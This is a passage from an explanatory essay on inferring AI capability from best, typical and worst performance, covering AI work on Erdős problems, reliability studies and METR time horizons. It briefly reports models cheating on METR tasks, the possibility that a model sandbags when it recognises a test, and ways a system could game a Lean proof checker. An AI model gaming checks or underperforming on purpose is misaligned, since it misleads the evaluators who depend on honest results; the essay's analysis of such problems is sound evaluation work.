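This holds only if the grader can tell valid proofs from faulty ones. Suppose a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of the faulty ones. In 1,000 attempts, the grader would accept about one valid proof and ten faulty ones, so about ten out of every eleven accepted proofs would be faulty.

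A limit on submissions prevents this build-up of errors. Epoch AI notes that the systems from OpenAI and Google could submit only one solution to each problem at the 2025 olympiad, and that their solutions to the five problems they solved had no logical gaps. It took this as evidence of reliability, since neither system could submit several attempts and rely on the graders to find a good one.

The other remedy is a better grader. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list ways a system might still try to cheat. It could prove an easier statement that looks similar, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, assume the conclusion as an axiom, or switch off part of the checking. To guard against this, they use a separate program that keeps its own copy of the statement,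 allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof.

### The October 2025 announcement

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Some became famous and others were forgotten. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, with 685 marked as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

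That month Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open so long. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Sawhney gave it to ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then searched for more published solutions. Their own account lists solutions to ten problems and partial progress in the literature on ten others.

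Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

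GPT-5's literature search was difficult, because the paper that answers an Erdős problem may not mention Erdős at all. Google's Gemini, for example, later found the answer to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper. But the claim in the announcement was that GPT-5 could solve open problems, and a literature search was not evidence of that.

### The first new proofs

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that they posted a proof of problem 333 on Christmas morning, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

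On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof, and Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, confirmed the logic. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem open but minor, and says known methods were enough to solve it. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved that month, turned out to be a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

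Barreto and Price had given the model some help. It made little progress when they told it nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until one looked sound. None of this help was mathematical, and a scaffold could supply all of it, so it takes little credit away from the model.

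Later in January, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. Terence Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found its argument rather different from them.

### Tao on unreported failures

These successes did not show how often models failed. In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) explained that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and make no progress have little reason to say so, and that their posts, if they write any, are less likely to spread than news of a success. Public reports are therefore heavily skewed towards successes.

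Tao praised a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failures as well as successes. The success rate on Erdős problems in the database was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that would still mean between six and twelve solutions. Tao called this an impressive number, but said that the vast majority of the solved problems were easy and that the median Erdős problem was not yet within reach of these AI tools.

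Two Google DeepMind studies, which also reported how many problems they covered, found similar rates. In January, researchers used Gemini to work through 700 problems marked open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they addressed 13, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. The success rate is 1.9% if all 13 count and 0.7% if only the new solutions do. The split is uncertain, since Quanta Magazine reports four new solutions and nine old ones.

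In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously settled four of them.

A project called First Proof tried to prevent AI systems from reusing existing answers by testing them on research problems that its contributors had solved but never published. In the first round, in early 2026, people soon found a partial solution to one problem on an archived copy of its contributor's website. In the second round, thirty experts judged proofs from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems had at least one proof that received a passing grade. That is a best-case figure, because a problem counted if any of the four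 systems solved it. The success rate was also much higher than on the Erdős problems, partly because each First Proof problem was known to have a short proof.

### From minor problems to famous ones

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture limits how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample using methods from a distant branch of mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a human had written a paper with this result, it would have deserved publication in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field.

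On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It had chosen problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioned failed attempts, including some on the Millennium Prize problems. It guesses that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried.

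Tao had made the same complaint about AI mathematics in general. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that he published as an essay, Tao (2026) said that "successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. He had argued similarly about the olympiad that a result means little without the rules that produced it.

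### Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős study

Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, and Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI designed a benchmark to answer Tao's complaint. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

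Each of five models attempted every conjecture once, without human help and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could run mathematical software and search 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems (3%). It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

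The score leaves out one remarkable result because it cost more than $300. Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. The disproof cost $405 at the model's actual prices. The model was able to spend more than $300 because OpenAI hadn't published those prices and the researchers had used a cheaper model's instead.

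Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across these attempts and the original run, the model resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
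| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model could solve two of these problems every time and the other three only sometimes. Its 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed, so its average chance of success on those was probably below 2% per attempt. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture resolved.

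These results pass the checks for misleading success better than any earlier announcement did. The computer check rules out lucky guesses and tricks, nobody guided the model, and the failures are on record. No proof of any of the conjectures was known. The six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three distinct arguments, which would be surprising if the model were reproducing one it had memorised. The study may even understate the model's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before translating it into Lean.

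The 3% and January's one or two percent are similar rates on very different problems. January's successes were mostly at the easy end of the full list, while Bloom chose the 68 problems from the hard end. A success rate on open problems can also stay low while models improve, because solved problems leave the list and the harder ones remain.

### The results of late 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the released results cover about 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000, and most of the rest as solved in special cases. It later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying many candidates.

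The average result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That average cost doesn't apply to the most striking result, because OpenAI said it had not used its standard procedure for it. This result proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never managed to rule them out.

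Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt. If so, people gave little guidance after the start. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI alone, or people who relied heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

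### Whether early successes are a good guide elsewhere

The January estimate of one or two percent was accurate at the time, and anyone who gave a model an Erdős problem that month should have expected it to fail. But the estimate was a poor guide to the rest of the year. Scientific American wrote early in 2026 that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems", and AI resolved the unit distance conjecture about three months later. The solutions to problems 728 and 281 were better evidence of what was coming. They showed that models could write new proofs at all, and better models and larger budgets then extended this ability to harder problems.

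Only the successes that had passed the checks deserved this weight. Someone who believed Weil's announcement in October 2025 would have made an accurate forecast from a mistaken claim, since GPT-5 had only found existing solutions.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to judging AI by its best cases, and people may be choosing it as their example because AI has already succeeded there. A system that succeeds once in 100 attempts is useful if a computer can discard the 99 failures. A theorem needs proving only once, whereas a customer-service agent has to succeed with every customer. Reliable checking also helps developers improve their models through reinforcement learning.

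Even in mathematics, these advantages shrink when people have to do the checking. If a model is right 1% of the time and an expert needs a day to read each proof, finding one valid proof takes about 100 days of work. The mathematician Daniel Litt looked over many early First Proof submissions and found most bogus. Tao reports that dozens of AI-generated proofs have been submitted to sites such as Bloom's, and that for many of them no expert has volunteered to check the argument.

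The Erdős record therefore supports judging by best cases when answers are easy to check and one success is enough. Hacking often meets both conditions. Apple's review was a partial check on the CRUX app, but it missed the invented telephone number. Medical and legal advice usually meets neither condition, because few clients can tell good advice from bad, and each client needs new advice. An early success in these fields is still evidence that a system can sometimes give good advice, but the history of the Erdős problems gives little reason to expect it to do so reliably soon.

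A verified proof is also evidence about only part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark tests whether models can solve problems, not find them, and that finding the right question is often harder. Tao adds that AI-written proofs tend to dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most original ones, so mathematicians still have to work out what the new idea was.

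## How well best, typical and worst performance predict one another

People rarely have all three summaries of a system's performance. A buyer may have seen only a demonstration, and a regulator may have only an average, so both have to guess the rest. Their guesses would be safe if people and systems that do well at their best also do well typically and seldom fail badly. Psychologists have tested whether people's best performance predicts their typical performance, and there is now similar evidence for AI agents.

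### Cashiers and price-checkers

When Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set out their three conditions for maximum performance in 1988, they also measured how fast and accurately supermarket cashiers processed groceries. They compared each cashier's ordinary work with their work under assessment, in samples of 635 and 735 people, and found low correlations. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, summarise the result as showing that what employees can do is only slightly related to what they will do.

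Supervisors' ratings in that study matched the cashiers' maximum performance better than their typical performance. One likely reason is that people work harder when the supervisor is looking.

Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation in a 2007 experiment. They asked 138 people, mostly psychology students, to look up computer products on two retailers' websites and type in the prices. Each person worked alone for most of 90 minutes, on a computer with games and unrestricted internet access, while software recorded every action. About halfway through, the experimenter came back and openly watched for five minutes.

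| | Alone, first period | Watched | Alone, second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |

When people were watched, nearly all of their extra effort apparently went into staying on the task rather than working faster. Dividing clicks by the share of time spent on the task gives between 13 and 14 clicks per working minute in all three periods. The same calculation for prices gives 0.93, 1.06 and 1.19, a steady rise that practice could explain.

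People's performance while being watched correlated at 0.65 with their performance in the first period when they worked alone and at 0.49 with the second. The two periods of working alone correlated at 0.73 with each other, so each predicted the other better than watched performance did. Noise may explain part of the difference, because at 0.87 prices a minute, five minutes yields only about four prices per person.

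In a later meta-analysis, Beus and Whitman estimated the correlation between typical and maximum job performance at 0.42. If both kinds of performance follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for maximum performance has a 64% chance of being in the top half for typical performance, compared with 50% for someone picked at random. The correlation depended on how complex the task was, how researchers measured performance and where they did the study.

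Sackett and colleagues attribute the gap to effort, so ability should matter most when people are trying hard. The experiment largely supports this. Knowledge test scores correlated at 0.50 with watched performance but only at 0.33 and 0.25 with unwatched performance. Time on the task showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.41 with watched performance and at 0.59 and 0.55 with unwatched performance. Klehe and Latham found a sharper split, in which ability and motivation both predicted typical performance but only ability predicted maximum performance.

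The effort account has weak points. In Klehe and Anderson's experiment, time on the task was still one of the best predictors of performance under observation, so watching people did not turn the job into a pure test of ability. People also searched less efficiently when watched than in the second unwatched period, perhaps because the experimenter distracted them or made them anxious. Some psychologists have also assumed that ability and motivation multiply, so that ability matters more in motivated people, but *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* found that this interaction makes up only about 9% of the variance in job performance that ability and motivation explain. The effort account doesn't depend on the interaction, because it requires only that people differ less in effort when everyone tries hard.

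Cascio and Aguinis apply the distinction to hiring. Candidates take selection tests under conditions that encourage maximum performance, but employers then judge the people they hire on ordinary work. Cascio and Aguinis think this mismatch may partly explain why selection procedures seldom account for more than a quarter of the variance in job performance.

### What stands in for effort in an AI system

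Computing time is the closest thing an AI agent has to effort. An agent that stops early without checking its answer resembles a worker who is coasting, and a larger token budget often helps it. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton University group whose safety score came up earlier, found that agents' use of tokens and computing varied widely between repeated runs of the same task, even with unchanged settings. Google's Gemini models and many of Anthropic's Claude models also took more actions on harder tasks.

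The comparison fails partly because a worker decides how hard to work, whereas the user or developer sets most of an AI system's compute budget. A gap between the system's best and typical results may therefore reflect the default settings more than the model, and changing those settings can quickly remove the gap.

Elicitation can also add ability, through new tools or further training. When it does, the effort account's assumption that the same ability lies behind both kinds of performance no longer holds.

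AI systems also don't get bored. Klehe and Anderson's participants spent less time on the task as the session went on, and eight others walked out and gave up their reward. An agent starts each run afresh, so its thousandth run should be as good on average as its first. Even with a fixed budget, its results still vary by chance, and effort explains none of that variation.

People do better when they know they are being assessed, but a model that recognises a test might sandbag and do worse.

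The 0.42 correlation also describes only how well one ranking of people predicts another. It can't be used to estimate how far one particular system will fall below its demonstration. If being watched exactly doubled every worker's output, the correlation would be perfect, but anyone who took the watched figure for the ordinary one would overestimate ordinary output by a factor of two. The study of cashiers is a good reason to measure best and typical performance separately in AI systems, but its numbers don't apply to them.

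### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 of GAIA's general-assistant tasks and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, then again with reworded instructions, with faults in its tools and with data in a different format.

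To measure how consistent the outcomes were, the researchers took the share p of runs that succeeded on each task, calculated

(2p − 1)²

and averaged the results over the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half and then equals one quarter. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same as (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Of the two imaginary systems that both average 80%, the one with an 80% chance on every task scores 0.36, and the one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks scores 1.

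An agent that fails all five times also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure separate from accuracy, and someone who knows that an agent always fails a task can at least plan around it. But an agent's score can fall when the agent improves. If it goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the office tasks described at the start show how much consistent failure can add to a consistency score. The model had the same outcome on all 20 attempts at 378 of the 507 tasks, so its consistency is at least 0.75. The 147 tasks it failed every time account for 0.29 of that 0.75.

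Five runs are also too few to measure consistency well. An agent that succeeds half the time has a true consistency of 0 but will score 0.2 on average over five runs, because chance sometimes produces four or five identical outcomes.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness to changes in wording, tools and data. Consistency covers whether the agent gets the same outcome when it repeats a task, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing. Consistency of outcome therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score, and someone who cares only whether the job gets done would need to look at it separately.

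The models became much more accurate over the 24 months, but their overall reliability rose only moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents' stated confidence came closer, on average, to their actual success rate. They also became better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures in customer service, but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it. Outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers think may be because larger models know more ways to approach a task. The formula may also have raised the smaller models' scores, since it counts always failing a task as consistent.

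These results show that rising accuracy is a poor guide to consistency as Rabanser and colleagues define it, but the number of tasks agents can be trusted with may still have grown. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0% to 50% to 100% as it learns, its consistency falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1. Meanwhile pass^5, the chance that five attempts all succeed, rises from 0% to about 3% to 100%.

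Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect system would not need a separate measure of reliability, but say that current systems are far from perfect. The formula shows that accuracy guarantees high consistency only when it is close to 100%. An agent with 95% accuracy must have a consistency of at least 0.81, however its failures are spread, but one with 60% accuracy could have a consistency as low as 0.04.

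The study has other limits. It used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The researchers set the temperature to zero where possible, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens, so agents may be less reliable at the settings people normally use. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early version of the paper, and the published version corrects it.

The customer-service tasks give some evidence about worst performance, because the agents had to follow rules such as checking a caller's identity and charging the right amount. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable models from each company had the best records, so better average performance went with fewer violations in ordinary runs. But each model had only 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks. Even if the runs were independent and none broke a rule, they would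 rule out only violation rates above about 2.3%. The study also didn't test attacks on the agents.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons relate an agent's reliability to the length of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. METR (2026) has had to explain that a horizon is not how long an agent can work by itself.

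The 80% horizons are much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. It would therefore be accurate to say either that the model handles tasks longer than a working day or that it becomes undependable after about an hour.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and noted that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is well ahead of what an informed forecaster expected at the start of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated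 AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. It could therefore do about two thirds of these tasks judged by its best run, but only about a third judged by its worst. With a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded at least once in six runs on 98% of the tasks and every time on fewer than 2%. Most of its unreliability came from differences between tasks, so a user who learned which tasks suited it could depend on it for those tasks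 far more than a 50% success rate would justify.

The horizons are imprecise. Cotra gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, partly because the test contained few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

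How evaluators score cheating can matter more than any of this. METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

If there were a fixed rule linking an agent's 50% horizon to its success at other lengths, one number would be enough to predict the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed such a rule in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work. An agent that gets through each minute with probability s then completes a task of t minutes with probability s^t. If T is its 50% horizon,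 this is the same as

P(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so T is a half-life. The agent completes a quarter of tasks twice as long as T and an eighth of tasks three times as long. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability q, set P(t) equal to q and solve for t:

t = T × ln(1/q) / ln 2

This gives 0.32 T for q = 0.8 and 0.015 T for q = 0.99, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

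Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant rate. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the reason is an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

P(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6. The horizon for success rate q is then T × (ln(1/q) / ln 2)^(1/k). With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 T, about half of what the constant-rate model predicts.

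The horizons that Metavert lists fit the falling rate better for every model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon from METR | 80% horizon if the rate is constant | 80% horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min | 58 min |
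| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min | 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min | 158 min |

The constant-rate prediction of the 80% horizon is too long for all six models, but for most of them individually it is within METR's margin of error. The six results aren't independent, because the models did the same tasks and a few unusual ones could have affected every result. METR also calculates both horizons from its own fitted curve. Hamilton's analysis is stronger evidence because it fits the runs directly and lets k take the value that best matches them.

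*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports another departure from a constant rate. The paper reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a simple relationship between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Under a constant rate, the longer tasks would have 15 times as many opportunities to go wrong.

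The failure rate can fall during a task even if agents don't become more careful as they go, because some tasks of a given length are easier than others. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent completes 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. If the hourly risk of failure is constant within each group, the agent will complete 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones. The average is 41%, well above the 25% expected if all tasks had the same constant risk. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that such a mixture explains at least part of the effect.

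People have a lower k than AI agents, about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks. An agent and a person with the same 50% horizon therefore have different success rates on tasks of other lengths. On a task four times as long as the horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds 20% of the time and a person succeeds 31% of the time. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, the agent succeeds 84% of the time and the person 74%.

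The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. With k = 0.6, the model with a 12-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under a constant rate. Ord reports that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. We can't tell from the data which is right, and Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to estimate them, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If 1% of the tasks had a broken grader, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

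### When one figure can stand in for another

Averages close to 0% or 100% predict the other measures well. If attempts are independent, the average over a set of tasks limits what pass^8 and pass@8 can be on those tasks.

| Average success | pass^8 (all eight succeed) | pass@8 (at least one succeeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% to 20% | 20% to 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% to 50% | 50% to 99.6% |
| 95% | 66% to 95% | 95% to 100% |
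| 99% | 92% to 99% | 99% to 100% |

Best-case scores are less informative about the average. A pass@10 of 60% is compatible with any average from 9% to 60%. A developer who publishes only pass@10 could remove this uncertainty by also publishing the average, which can be calculated from the same runs.

A system's 50% horizon can be used to roughly estimate its 80% horizon. In the six pairs above, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, with a median of 17%. Some of the variation is probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's method predicted unseen results better, on 11 of 12 measures, when it used the same steepness for every system's curve. If the curves are equally steep, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every system. If the median ratio also held for GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours.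 This estimate extrapolates to much longer tasks, and METR has changed its task set since publishing those six pairs.

Trends in one measure of performance predict another measure better than levels do. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If the 80% horizon stays at 17% of the 50% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, models should complete 80% of tasks of a given length about nine months after they first complete half of them. A forecaster could reasonably use the 50% horizon to predict the 80% horizon in this way. The corresponding delay for 99% can't be estimated with any confidence, because two plausible curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, or about 16 months of progress.

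Rankings carry over between best, typical and worst performance only when the systems differ a lot or fail in similar ways. GPT-5.5 will outrank GPT-4 Turbo on almost any summary measure of the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average on the office tasks, but which one ranks higher depends on whether the measure requires one success or 20 in a row.

None of these substitutions is safe when the kind of work changes. METR's horizons come mainly from self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Its November update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.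 Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results were much worse than the software results alone would have suggested.

Rare, serious failures are the hardest to predict from the other measures, because they barely change an average and the best runs contain no mistakes. To learn how often an agent will delete a database, a company has to count deletions and near misses over a very large number of runs. Alternatively, it can restrict the agent's permissions so that the agent can't delete the database.

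## Reasoning from a single reported case to a claim about capability

Most people learn what AI systems can do from single cases, such as a screenshot of a silly answer or an announcement that a model has solved a hard problem. A case of this kind can bear on three different claims:

- The system can do the task at all.
- It does the task at some rate, such as 80% of the time.
- It always does the task.

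One genuine success shows that a system can do a task, and one genuine failure shows that it doesn't always do it. "Genuine" excludes lucky guesses, faulty graders and the other false signals already described. Neither result establishes how often the system succeeds, because a system that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that fails once in 10,000 can each produce both a success and a failure.

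The headline "AI can now do this" literally means that AI can succeed at least once, but many readers take it to mean that AI usually succeeds. "AI can't do this" means that AI never succeeds, which one failure can't establish. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse scientific data, reports running each main prompt five times and notes that this supports claims that a behaviour exists but doesn't test how common it is. Even if all five runs show the behaviour, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends down to about 48%.

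### How the choice of case changes its weight

A likelihood ratio measures how much evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a system's success rate on some task is either 50% or 1%. If a company announces a single attempt in advance and the attempt succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.01, or 50 to 1 in favour of the higher rate.

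Now suppose the company makes 500 attempts in private and publishes one success. This shows that at least one of the 500 attempts succeeded, which would almost certainly happen at either rate.

| Attempts made | Chance of a success to show if the rate is 50% | Chance of a success to show if the rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63.4% | 1.6 |
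| 500 | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 1.007 |

The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 20% prior probability that the higher rate is right rises to 93% after the success announced in advance, but only to 20.1% after the success picked from 500 attempts.

Readers seldom know how many attempts the company made, and even a slight suspicion that it made many weakens the evidence. If there is a 90% chance that it made one attempt and a 10% chance that it made 500, the likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 5.

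*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a similar example with a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. A speaker tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three tosses, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker was reporting every head, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The reported facts are the same in both cases, so a listener has to consider the rule the speaker used to choose them.

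Selected evidence still has some value. One success selected from 500 attempts can't distinguish a 50% success rate from a 1% rate, but it favours 1% over one in 100,000 by about 200 to 1. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore any unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best cases on their own side has no reason to assume there are more hidden ones, and should take the other side's facts into account.

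### Failures among a billion uses

Selection has the same effect on failures. If a chatbot makes a certain kind of error once in a million uses, a billion uses will produce about 1,000 examples. An error rate of 1% would produce ten million. Critics could publish 50 absurd answers in either case, so those answers hardly help to tell the two rates apart. But a failure on one question chosen in advance would be 10,000 times as likely at the 1% rate.

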